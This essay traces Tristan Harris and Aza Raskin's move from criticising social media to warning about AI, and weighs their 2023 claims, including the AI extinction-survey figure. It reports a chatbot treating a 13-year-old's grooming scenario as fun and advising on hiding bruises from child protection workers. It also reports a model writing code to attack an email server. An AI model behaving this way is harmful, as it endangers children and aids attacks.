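# Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin: from social media critique to warnings of AI catastrophe

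## Harris and Raskin's critique of social media before 2023

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin are American technology designers who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a nonprofit that campaigns about the effects of consumer technology on people and politics. They became widely known through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about social media. Since March 2023 they have warned mostly about artificial intelligence. Their earlier work criticises the attention economy, the business of capturing people's attention and selling it to advertisers. Companies in this business measure engagement (user activity such as clicks, viewing time and shares) and design their ranking systems to increase it. Harris and Raskin trace addiction, polarisation and misinformation to that single commercial aim. They later applied much of the same reasoning to AI, so the accuracy of their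 social media critique bears on their AI warnings.

### Careers and the founding of CHT

At Stanford, Harris studied in the Persuasive Technology Lab, where the psychologist B.J. Fogg taught engineering students how software can change behaviour. He graduated in 2006 and then ran a start-up called Apture, and much of his later argument generalises from that experience. Apture let readers of a news site highlight a phrase and learn more about it on the spot. Harris told a Stanford audience in *Making Technology Less Manipulative* (2017) that he thought he was helping people learn, but he had to sell the product to the Economist, a customer, as a way to increase the time readers spent on its website.

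Google bought Apture in 2011. In 2013, according to The Week's *How Silicon Valley hooks us*, Harris sent ten colleagues a slide presentation titled "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention". He argued in it that some 50 designers at three Californian companies were influencing what two billion people think and do. Harris expected Google to fire him, but he recalled that 150 people had the slides open at once the next morning and 450 later that day. According to The Week, about 5,000 employees eventually read them. An executive gave Harris a corner of a lab in New York to study ethical persuasion, and Harris says he chose his own title, "design ethicist". InsideHook's *Former Google Product Philosopher Thinks Technology Is Purposely Addictive* dates his departure from Google to December 2015, while a Deutsche Telekom biography dates it to 2016.

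Harris left to run Time Well Spent, a campaign for design that respects users' time. Stanford still introduced him as the campaign's co-founder in November 2017, and Vox's *How technology is designed to bring out the worst in us* (2018) described the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) as recently founded that February, which places its founding between those dates. Mark Zuckerberg adopted the campaign's slogan, "time well spent", as a goal for Facebook in January 2018, and Apple and Google announced screen-time tools within months.

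Raskin came to the subject through interface design. His father, Jef Raskin, started the Macintosh project at Apple. In 2006, while working at the consultancy Humanized, Raskin designed infinite scroll, as BGR reports. Before then, readers who reached the bottom of a page had to click for the next one, which gave them a chance to stop. Raskin removed that click to make browsing easier, and in Masters of Scale's *I regret it* he says he was blind to how companies would use the idea. He now estimates that scrolling wastes half a million human lifetimes every month. According to his biography for *AI Dilemma* (2023), he went on to head user experience at Mozilla and to found Massive Health, a health-data company that Jawbone bought. Since 2017 he has worked on the Earth Species Project, which he leads with Britt Selvitelle and which uses AI to try to decode animal communication. By September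 2026, according to Utopias with Dr. Ramesh Srinivasan's *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?*, he had also testified in New Mexico's child-safety trial against Meta.

### The attention-economy argument

Harris set out the argument most fully at the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* hearing on 25 June 2019. He argues that because users pay nothing and advertisers pay for attention, a platform's revenue depends on how much attention it captures, whatever its founders hope to do for the world. He thinks Zuckerberg faces the same dilemma that he himself faced at Apture, with far more money at stake, and he does not accuse the founders of bad faith.

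Attention is also finite, so platforms must take it from one another. Once one company shows how many followers each person has, its rivals need something as compelling. Harris calls this a "race to the bottom of the brain stem", and he describes its stages in his testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. Designers began with "pull to refresh", which works like a slot machine, and with infinite scroll. Then came likes and follower counts, which make people want attention from others, and then photo filters that alter how teenagers see themselves. A company that held back alone would lose users to its rivals.

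Platforms then began competing through algorithms. A platform builds a statistical model of each user from that user's past clicks and views (Harris calls it a voodoo doll) and uses it to predict which video or post will keep the person looking at the screen longest. By 2019 recommendations drove 70 percent of viewing on YouTube. When Nicholas Thompson, then editor of WIRED, objected that YouTube might also recommend something illuminating, Harris replied that the system optimises for what keeps people watching, which is only sometimes what they want. Thompson published the exchange in *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*, an October 2018 conversation that also included the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

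The harms follow from this gap without anyone intending them. In his April 2019 speech *Humane*, Harris gave flat-earth videos as an example. He cited data, then about two years old, in which 20 percent of Google search results on the topic favoured the theory, compared with 35 percent of YouTube search results and 90 percent of YouTube's recommendations. He also described how Facebook's system for suggesting groups could lead a new mother from a parenting group to an anti-vaccine one and on to other conspiracy theories. He argued that such harms reinforce one another, because shorter attention spans favour simpler messages, simpler messages provoke more outrage, and outraged people find it harder to agree on anything. CHT called the whole system "human downgrading", and its paper *Technology is Downgrading Humanity; Let's Reverse That Trend Now* identifies the race for attention as "the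 underlying cause".

This is why Harris had little patience with advice to switch off notifications. He wanted platforms to move away from advertising and the law to treat them as fiduciaries, which must act in their users' interest as doctors and lawyers must.

The early steps of the argument are fairly solid, since they describe how these companies earn money and compete. The later ones rely on striking examples, some of which were already out of date. In the same April speech, Harris acknowledged that YouTube had reduced its recommendations of flat-earth, anorexia and anti-vaccine videos. So outside pressure had changed what the system recommended without changing the business model. Harris argued that YouTube had fixed only the English-language cases that journalists noticed.

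Harris's statistics also call for caution. He told the Senate that high depressive symptoms among teenage girls rose 170 percent between 2010 and 2017, after nearly two decades of decline. Two months earlier, he had shown a graph in which the share of girls with such symptoms rose slowly from 17 percent in 1991 to about 21 percent around 2013. The two accounts disagree about the earlier trend, and a 170 percent increase from anywhere near 20 percent would mean that more than half of all girls had high depressive symptoms. A rise that coincides with the spread of social media also doesn't show what caused it, though Harris said the research showed this "pretty deterministically". *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, a hostile 2023 article in The Daily Beast, similarly criticizes Harris for presenting "email apnea", the idea that people stop breathing properly while reading email,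 as settled medicine in the Google presentation.

### *The Social Dilemma* and Facebook's rebuttal

The film did more to widen the critique's audience than to add to its argument. Its director, Jeff Orlowski, had made two documentaries about climate change. In Mizuho's *Speaker Series with Jeff Orlowski, Award-Winning Filmmaker and Founder of Exposure Labs* (2021), he described the thesis he took from his interviewees, that polarisation, viral misinformation and rising self-harm among teenagers look like separate problems but come from one business model. Most of the people making this case on screen were former insiders, and Harris was the main voice.

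Netflix counted 38 million households watching *The Social Dilemma* in its first 28 days, according to The Streamable's *'Enola Holmes', 'The Old Guard', and 'Project Power' Saw 75+ Million Viewers*. That figure somewhat overstates the film's audience, because Netflix had stopped requiring a household to watch 70 percent of a title, and What's on Netflix describes the company's 28-day counts as two-minute views. The film was the first documentary to be the most popular film on Netflix in any month. In March 2023, Steve Wozniak said while introducing a talk by Harris and Raskin that 100 million people in 190 countries had seen it.

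Reviewers split over whether the film's simplicity was a virtue. Santa Clara University's *The Social Dilemma Is a Half-Missed Opportunity* pointed out that many keen users do not know that algorithms choose the posts they see, so material familiar in Silicon Valley was news to them. A critic at the Hoover Institution accused the film of being manipulative itself, because it displayed impressive credentials only for the people on its side. The Daily Beast criticized Harris for saying that nobody had ever said such things about the bicycle, when in fact people had.

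Facebook replied to the film in early October 2020 with a seven-point statement, *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong* (2020), which ThePrint (2020) reported. The company called the film sensationalist and complained that its makers had consulted nobody who currently worked at the platforms. It argued that polarisation existed long before Facebook and that most of what people see there is everyday content from friends and family. It also listed its safeguards, including more than 70 fact-checking partners and the removal of over 22 million pieces of hate speech in a single quarter.

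Facebook's claims about time spent bear most directly on Harris's argument. The company said that it did not reward its News Feed teams for increasing time spent, and that a 2018 ranking change in favour of "meaningful social interactions" had cut use by 50 million hours a day. That is roughly 80 seconds a day for each of the 2.3 billion users in Harris's testimony. Still, the cut shows that a dominant company can give up some attention when it chooses to, which one would not expect from the strictest version of the race argument. But comments and shares are also engagement, so Facebook had partly replaced one measure of engagement with another.

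Barnet and Bossio (2020), in *Netflix's The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media*, called Facebook's response misleading but also faulted the film for offering no tangible solution. In January 2021 an interviewer raised Facebook's defence that it was only selling advertising, and Orlowski replied that the move from older advertising was like going from "a BB gun to a nuclear weapon". He argued that everyone who drives past a billboard sees the same thing and can object to it, whereas an online advertiser can test thousands of versions of a message on different people. He was more flexible about addiction, telling TheWrap, in *Facebook Criticizes Netflix Doc 'The Social Dilemma' for 'Distorted View'*, that what mattered was that designers had built the apps to bring people back, not the word itself. Neither reply addresses whether Facebook's ranking causes polarisation.

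### What experiments on feeds have found

Researchers began testing that question directly within weeks of the film's release. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, to randomly assign consenting users to altered feeds. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for three months, in samples of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. As Harris would expect, people in the chronological group spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, which would probably surprise him. Their political polarisation did not change measurably. In a companion experiment, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent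 but not polarizing*, cut the content that about 23,000 users saw from politically like-minded sources by roughly a third. This did not measurably change their attitudes either, which is evidence against Orlowski's "filter bubble" account.

These results weaken the claim that ranking algorithms polarise people, at least over a few months, but they do not refute it. Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in place during part of the study, so the ordinary ranking was perhaps milder than usual. Harris's claim was always about whole societies. He told the Senate that people who never use these platforms still live among, and vote alongside, people who do. An experiment that changes only some users' feeds cannot detect an effect of that kind.

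A later experiment, which made a more specific change to feeds, did find an effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports a study of 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US campaign. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party, or support for undemocratic acts, up or down in their feeds. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this with about three years of ordinary change in American opinion. What a feed promotes can therefore quickly change how people feel about their opponents, though a two-point change is far short of a societal breakdown. None of these experiments tested effects on teenagers' mental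 health, which remains a separate dispute.

### What they said about AI before 2023

Harris's early warnings about AI were about social media feeds. Harris (2017), in *The End Game of AI*, brought up the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips wrecks the world to make more of them. Safety researchers worried about building such an AI one day, but Harris told his audience that "we already built a runaway AI" and had called it a news feed. In *A More Ergonomic Relationship with Tech* (2017), he challenged the usual reassurance that people could always pull the plug. He said someone could physically switch Facebook off, but too much now depended on it. He and Raskin later described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI, an idea Harris was already expressing in 2017.

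In his conversation with Harris, Harari also raised the arms race between countries over AI and called for global cooperation on regulating its development. Harris agreed, and described the race as a "multipolar trap", in which nobody wants to build autonomous killer drones but each side builds them for fear that the other will. He added that developers were "racing as fast as possible" to create what they should probably create as slowly as possible. In such a race dynamic, each competitor speeds up for fear of losing to the others, so none can safely slow down alone. According to Thompson's transcript, then, Harris applied this idea to AI development more than four years before he built a campaign on it.

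In 2019 Harris explicitly contrasted two dangers of technology. In April he said that everyone was watching for the point when technology would overtake human strengths, but that "there's this much earlier moment when technology actually overwhelms human weaknesses". In June he told the Senate that people had worried about losing their jobs to superior machines and "missed this earlier point when technology hacks human weaknesses". The comparison comes from his childhood as a magician, since a magician does not need to be cleverer than the audience, only to know where its attention fails. The Verge Today quoted an unnamed technology executive who complained that Harris saw people as "pawns".

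Harris was steering attention away from a moment that roughly corresponds to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. He argued that the damage already being done by much simpler systems was more urgent, but he did not say that AGI would never come or would be harmless. He expected AI to get better at manipulation, and he warned both audiences about synthetic media, showing computer-generated faces in April and calling deepfakes "checkmate" on the limits of the human mind in June. He did not argue to either audience that AI could cause human extinction.

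Nor were large language models. These are AI systems trained to predict text, which can then write, answer questions and produce code. To train one, a developer removes words from a vast body of writing, or cuts it off partway, and adjusts the model until it predicts the missing words well. In their March 2023 talk, Harris recalled having "been skeptical of AI" and gave the example of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, misunderstanding a simple request. Raskin, who had worked with AI on animal communication since 2017, seems to have been less skeptical. He recalled trying in January 2022 to explain to reporters that a new program could make pictures nobody had seen before. They nodded along, he said, and then asked which image database the pictures came from.

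## The March 2023 talk and New York Times essay

Harris and Raskin say they took up AI because people who were building it asked them to. According to Center for Humane Technology's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023), staff at companies developing generative AI came to them worried about how fast their employers were releasing it. In the talk, Harris compared this to a phone call in 1944 from Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. His imagined Oppenheimer warns that the world is about to change, that people are deploying the new technology dangerously, and that he needs help from outside. Harris and Raskin told their audience that Oppenheimer stood for a large number of worried people, some of whom might be in the room. Harris named none of them, so his listeners had to rely on his account of how many there were and what they feared. He was still telling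 the story in 2026, when he said on the podcast Talk Easy that the calls came from inside "some of the AI labs".

The two men turned these worries into a presentation called "The AI Dilemma". TED Tech's *The AI Dilemma*, a podcast listing, mentions presentations in New York, Washington and San Francisco and describes the recorded talk as their culmination. The Daily Beast places the New York event a month after an open letter of late March. That cannot be right, because the same article cites a March column about the event and embeds a post by the columnist dated 2 March. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* dates the San Francisco recording to 9 March 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released its more capable model GPT-4 five days later.

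### The argument of the talk

Raskin began with three rules. Anyone who invents a technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities. If the technology confers power, it starts a race. If the competitors do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, and no single competitor can stop it. He illustrated the first rule with mass-produced cameras, which led the lawyer Louis Brandeis to work out a right to privacy that the American constitution did not mention.

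Harris and Raskin then applied the rules to social media, which they called humanity's first contact with AI. They named its ranking systems "curation AI", because these choose what people see. They accepted that social media had given people a voice and helped small businesses find customers, as the companies had promised, but said that the race for attention had still done damage and that "humanity lost". Second contact was with "creation AI", the systems that generate new content. Here too they accepted the promises, such as faster programming and help with scientific problems, and asked what the race behind them would do. Much of the talk's argument depends on this comparison, and Harris presented the damage from social media as settled when, at least for polarisation, it was not.

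They then explained why this contact would move faster. Until 2017, specialists in vision, speech and robotics used different methods, and a small gain in one field did little for the others. Then researchers invented the transformer, a model design that can treat almost anything as language. It treats a picture as a row of patches and speech as a row of small sounds, and predicts the missing piece as it would a missing word. After that, an advance in one field could help all of them. Their examples included reconstructing what someone sees from a brain scan, locating people in a room from wifi signals, and imitating a voice from three seconds of audio. Raskin had also pasted code from an email server into an OpenAI model and received a working program to attack it. He concluded that "this is the year that all content-based verification breaks", and that 2024 would be "the last human election".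 He meant that humans would still run for office, but the side with more computing power would win.

Harris and Raskin then described abilities that surprise a model's developers. A model can suddenly do arithmetic once developers enlarge it, or start answering questions in Persian after they have trained it to answer them only in English. They also gave more alarming examples from chemistry and theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person is thinking. Developers cannot easily promise that a model is safe to release if they do not know in advance what it will be able to do.

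AI could also speed up its own improvement. Raskin described a system that writes its own training examples and keeps those that raise its test scores, and another that made a quarter of the code it worked on run two and a half times faster. He said that nuclear weapons don't make stronger nuclear weapons, but "AI makes stronger AI". He called the result a "double exponential" and offered a forecasting contest as evidence that even experts underestimate it. In 2021 professional forecasters expected AI to reach 52 percent on competition mathematics in four years, and it passed 50 percent in less than one. Raskin acknowledged that researchers had not yet fully applied the code-improving method to the model itself, so his examples showed only parts of a self-improving loop.

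Harris and Raskin argued that competition would push all this into people's lives before anyone understood it. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook. Raskin expected AI companies to enter a "race to intimacy", rather than compete for attention as social media companies had, because the chatbot with the closest relationship to a user would win. He also imagined a system called AlphaPersuade that would practise persuasion against itself, as AlphaGo had practised the game of Go, until it was more persuasive than any human.

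Harris and Raskin wanted society to act on AI before it reached the stage they called entanglement, as social media already had. Teenagers without an Instagram account were socially excluded, journalists needed Twitter, and election campaigns ran through the platforms. By the time the harms were plain, too much depended on social media for governments to regulate it easily. This is a good reason to act early, but it also means relying on less evidence, and much of the later dispute about the talk is about that tradeoff.

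### The Snapchat test

Their most concrete example was My AI, a chatbot that Snap had introduced for Snapchat on 27 February. On the day of the recorded talk, Raskin posed as a 13-year-old girl and told it that she had met a man 18 years older, who was taking her out of state around her birthday. The chatbot called this fun. When she mentioned having sex for the first time, it told her to wait until she was ready and to practise safe sex, but suggested candles or music. It never treated the situation as grooming. Harris (2023) posted the results the next day, along with an exchange in which My AI explained how to cover a bruise before a visit from child protection workers.

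The case closely fits the talk's argument. Harris thought Snap had added the chatbot to avoid losing users to companies that had one. My AI appeared at the top of a child's friends list and would still answer after the friends had gone to bed. He wrote that even if Snap fixed this failure, it could not screen the endless variety of conversations a 13-year-old might start.

On stage, Harris said that about 100 million Snapchat users were under 25. He did not mention that only Snapchat's two million paying subscribers could use My AI at the time, though his post did. The post also correctly predicted that access would expand. Fox Business' *Tech experts warn Snapchat’s ‘My AI' major ‘misstep’ has ‘dangers ahead’* reports that the chatbot became available to nearly 750 million monthly users in April.

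A few conversations can't show how often My AI failed, but the Washington Post found similar failures in its own test. When its reporter posed as a 15-year-old, the chatbot gave advice on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis, according to Fast Company Middle East. On 21 March the Colorado senator Michael Bennet (2023) cited both tests in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Snap, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. He asked whether they had assessed the dangers to young users before releasing their chatbots. In May he told Axios (2023) that the replies he had just received "run the gamut", starting with companies still thinking the matter through.

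### What they asked for

Harris and Raskin had asked the safety researchers they knew what would help most. Harris said the answer was to slow down the public deployment of AI systems, as distinct from research and training. "This is not about stopping the research," he told the audience, and he compared public release to testing nuclear weapons above ground. He wanted AI makers to bear the burden of proving their systems safe, as drug companies and aircraft manufacturers do.

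Raskin relayed two further proposals. Know-your-customer rules would require a company to establish who was getting access to a new model. Liability rules would make the company pay for harm its model caused, even after the model leaked, much as a parent pays for what a child breaks in a supermarket.

Since no company could safely slow down alone, Harris and Raskin wanted the companies to negotiate an agreement. They also wanted laboratory heads, safety experts and civic figures to hold a televised discussion. Their model was *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched, and the panel discussion that followed. Harris called that panel an example of democratic dialogue. Micah Sifry objected in The Connector's *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right* that the panel included Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara and other architects of American nuclear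 policy. A mass movement for a nuclear freeze had already won local votes across the country and brought a million people to Central Park in 1982. Sifry's history exposes a gap in the plan, because Harris and Raskin said much more about getting powerful people to talk than about what would make them agree.

Harris and Raskin had prepared an answer to the objection that America would lose to China if it slowed down. Harris argued that reckless deployment would itself make America lose, because it would leave society too divided for democracy to work. He added that the Chinese government considered large language models unsafe and was not releasing them to its population, since it could not control their output. Raskin argued that Chinese developers followed American work closely and learned most from models that anyone could download. Facebook had recently shared a model with researchers,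 and within days someone had leaked it online. They argued that American companies could therefore do research "as fast as possible", in Harris's words, and keep their lead while releasing less.

The Facebook example supports only part of this answer. The model leaked from a release meant for researchers, which is a reason to guard a model's underlying files. The leak provides little evidence about whether slower releases of consumer chatbots, whose files stay with the company, would slow China's progress.

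### The extinction figure

Near the start of the talk, Harris said that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from "our inability to control AI". He asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half its engineers gave it those odds of crashing. A few minutes later he said the talk was not about "the AGI apocalypse". Raskin explained the phrase as the fear that an AI would become smarter than people, improve itself and carry out a badly worded wish with lethal results. He called this "a significant and real concern" but said they had come to talk about something else. Towards the end, Harris repeated the extinction figure and the plane comparison.

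Their most memorable number described a danger they had set aside, and their main proposal, slower deployment, did not address it. Slower deployment would give schools, courts and elections time to adapt, but it would not stop a company from losing control of a model that it was still training as fast as it could. Harris and Raskin used the number to argue for caution, not as their own forecast, and Raskin did not endorse it. When Lester Holt of NBC asked him where he stood on it, in an interview transcribed in *Video Link* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he answered "I don't know!" and returned to the plane comparison.

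Steven Levy of Wired attended the New York presentation and came away thinking mainly of the apocalypse. He titled his column "How to Start an AI Panic". The Daily Beast reports that he likened the rhetoric to *The Social Dilemma*, whose tone he compared to *Reefer Madness*, the 1930s film about the horrors of marijuana. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes his summary of the lecture. He agreed that companies should release AI thoughtfully, but found it "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse". Levy heard a version given at least a week before the recorded one, so he may not have heard the disclaimer. His complaint seems fair even with the disclaimer, because an audience that has just imagined boarding a doomed plane is unlikely to connect that image with a different topic.

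### The essay with Harari

The New York Times published the essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), on 24 March. The podcast Your Undivided Attention released the talk the same day, in the episode *The AI Dilemma* (2023). The essay opened with the plane analogy. Harari, Harris and Raskin described the research group AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the source of the figure, more carefully than Harris had on stage, adding that the question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They then wrote that companies building today's language models were racing to put all of humanity on that plane.

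The middle of the essay concerns a different danger. It calls language "the operating system of human culture" because people create laws, money, religions and nations through it. The essay argues that a machine that masters language can therefore influence all of these without robots or brain implants. It could write political speeches and holy books for new cults, and form intimate relationships with people whose weaknesses it knows. "By 2028, the U.S. presidential race might no longer be run by humans," the essay warns. The talk had made a similar but firmer claim about 2024. The essay also warns that democracy, which it describes as a conversation, would fail once machines had corrupted the language it depends on.

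This part seems to be largely Harari's. In the talk, Raskin had credited him with the idea that AI is to "the virtual and symbolic world" what nuclear weapons are to the physical one, and with the remark that non-humans had last created persuasive myths at the advent of religion. That is a reason a text generator might matter more than it appears to. But a model can produce fluent language without persuading people who can also consult friends, rivals and newspapers, and Harari and his colleagues gave no measure of how persuasive the models of 2023 were.

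The essay kept the talk's account of first and second contact, its comparison with drug testing and its reply about China. It left out almost all the technical explanation, the Snapchat test, the know-your-customer and liability proposals, and the speakers' statement that the AGI apocalypse was not their subject. Instead of specific measures, it called on world leaders to "buy time to upgrade our 19th-century institutions for an A.I. world". Newspaper readers therefore had less reason to treat the extinction figure as separate from the rest of the argument.

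### The pause letter

Within days, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, made a more specific demand. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the time to agree on safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. The letter is dated 22 March, but Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, wrote on 30 March that it had come out the day before. By then more than 1,200 people had signed, including Elon Musk.

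Harris, Raskin and Harari, who wrote the essay, were all signatories. The Daily Beast names Harris and Harari, and the list published by OODA Loop includes Raskin.

By signing the letter, Harris and Raskin went further than they had in the talk. On 9 March Harris had said that companies could keep researching at full speed, but by the end of the month he had signed a call to halt training of the largest models. Under the letter's terms, the pause did not apply to AI development in general, so the change was smaller than it may look. The new position also fit the extinction figure better, because a training pause at least bears on the danger of losing control. In May, in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Complexity of Technology’s Consequences Is Going Up Exponentially*, Harris described the pause as one of two ways to close the gap between technology and government, the other being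 to make institutions adapt much faster.

### From one panic to the next?

Several critics found the warnings familiar. The Daily Beast argued that social media's critics had lost the public's attention to AI safety researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and "hastily adjusted their messaging to compete". In Techdirt, Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the warnings "Panic-as-a-Business" and accused Harris of making a living from fears for which he offered no evidence. Sifry suggested in The Connector that a cynic would say technologists benefit from exaggerating the power of technology, since it puts them at the centre of the solution. Grady and Castro (2023) made a broader complaint in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, arguing that exaggerated fears were crowding out reasonable discussion and urging policymakers to hold off on new laws aimed at generative AI.

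The Daily Beast's account of the pivot has a problem with dates. It cites Yudkowsky's Time article as an example of the competition, but Techdirt says he wrote it because he thought the pause letter did not go far enough. Harris and Raskin had been giving their talk for weeks by then. Harris had also described the race to develop AI in 2018, so neither the subject nor the reasoning was new to him. But his priorities had changed, because in 2019 he had put present harms ahead of superhuman machines, and by 2023 he was opening with human extinction.

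Harris and Raskin anticipated some of this criticism. They warned the San Francisco audience that people at parties would call them crazy and ask them to point to the harm, which would be as hard to show as it had been with social media. They insisted they were not against the technology. Besides his work on animal communication, Raskin had built himself a Spanish tutor with ChatGPT in about 15 minutes. Harris told Issues in Science and Technology that his goal was not "a no-technology society" and praised Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, for using AI to find policies that opposing groups could agree on.

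In May, the Center for Humane Technology answered five common objections. It responded to the claim that AI's benefits outweigh its harms by saying that a dysfunctional society would be unable to realise many of those benefits. It accepted that companies need to test AI with real people, but said this was different from building immature systems into basic services that the economy then depends on. It also argued that the greatest danger came from ordinary people's everyday use of AI, not from criminals. These are serious replies to anyone who thinks AI needs no special caution, but they do not answer Sifry's narrower complaint about hyperbole, since someone can favour slower deployment and still doubt that 2024 would be the last human election.

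When the journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris on the extinction figure, he told her, "Don't trust one survey," according to The Daily Beast. The Times essay, which he built around that same survey, probably came before the interview, although The Daily Beast places it weeks later. Center for Humane Technology's *Feed Drop* (2023), which introduced a rebroadcast of the interview on 2 June, described the conversation as recent. Either way, Harris gave the survey more prominence in print than he was willing to defend in conversation.

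## How accurate the 2023 claims were

### The extinction figure

The survey behind Harris and Raskin's best-known number contained three questions about catastrophe, and the answers depended on the wording. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the questions in full. One asked respondents to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was 5 percent. Some 48 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent, and a quarter gave it zero.

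The survey's lead researcher, Katja Grace, thought in retrospect that "extremely bad" was ambiguous, so she added two more explicit questions and put each to a random part of the sample. One asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of its 149 answers was 5 percent. The other asked how likely human inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. The median of its 162 answers was 10 percent. Sundin (2023) reports in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that 81 of those 162 people gave 10 percent or more.

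These medians are in the wrong order, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be likelier than all the ways combined. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the result weird. She suggested that it arose because different people answered each question and the middle of the range lay close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent, so each median could easily land on either figure. Harris and Raskin's number came from the question with the higher median.

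They also misquoted the survey question, in two ways. On stage, Harris spoke only of humans going "extinct from our inability to control AI". He had the right question but left out its second half, so his listeners could not know that some respondents may have had disempowerment in mind rather than death. The Times essay restored the missing words, and Stuff's *Hold your AI horses experts warn* (2023) quotes its sentence, which gives the danger as "human extinction (or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment) from future AI systems". But this leaves out the inability to control AI, so it describes the broader question, where the median was 5 percent and fewer than half can have answered 10 percent or more. The essay also attributed the finding to more than 700 academics and researchers, which is the number who took any part of the survey.

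Critics mostly objected to how few responses the claim rested on. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that only 81 people had answered 10 percent or more. Nirit Weiss-Blatt quoted Mitchell in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* and called the claim false. Weiss-Blatt added that the question had no timeframe, that some respondents were students, and that AI Impacts drew its staff and money largely from organisations already worried about extinction. The Daily Beast reports that Kara Swisher put it to Harris that the survey was not peer-reviewed and that the figure rested on one question with around 150 responses. Sundin gave the response rate as 4 percent, dividing 162 by 4,271.

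That last calculation is a mistake, because AI Impacts never showed the question to most of the people in the denominator. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, explains that she keeps the survey short by assigning most questions at random to between 5 and 50 percent of respondents. In the 2023 edition, an average of 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it. Using a random subset makes an estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. With 162 answers, the usual margin of error is about eight percentage points, so "half" could easily have been 43 or 57 percent of the people willing to take the survey.

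A better objection is that the people who responded may differ from those who ignored the email. Grace has a fairly good answer to this too. Her 2023 invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5 percent median as everyone else. Those respondents seem unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm.

Grace has less of an answer to the complaint about framing. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume the existence of a machine that not every researcher expects to be built. He also doubted that most respondents had done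 a careful risk analysis. Grace concedes that researchers' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that shortening the result to "risk of extinction", as Harris had done, can mislead.

The larger 2023 edition went to authors from six publication venues and received 2,778 responses. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Most respondents also thought good outcomes from human-level machines were more likely than bad ones. The 2022 result was therefore not due to its smaller sample, though "half" is at the top of the 2023 range. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but Grace still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

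O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking experts for probabilities, which they think hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked researchers an open question about what one thing most worried them about AI. About 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up around three times as often, and only 9 percent of the sample thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The 4,260 usable responses came from about 4 percent of the authors they had emailed, so this survey, like Grace's, is vulnerable to self-selection. The two findings are also compatible, because a researcher can put extinction at 10 percent and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. But the 2024 responses do undermine the picture of a profession preoccupied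 with extinction.

These surveys also don't capture opinion at the end of 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a panel raised its expectations of AI's overall impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and Geoffrey Hinton has estimated 10 to 20 percent. The views of prominent individuals can't replace a survey, but they make it harder to dismiss the number as an invention of campaigners.

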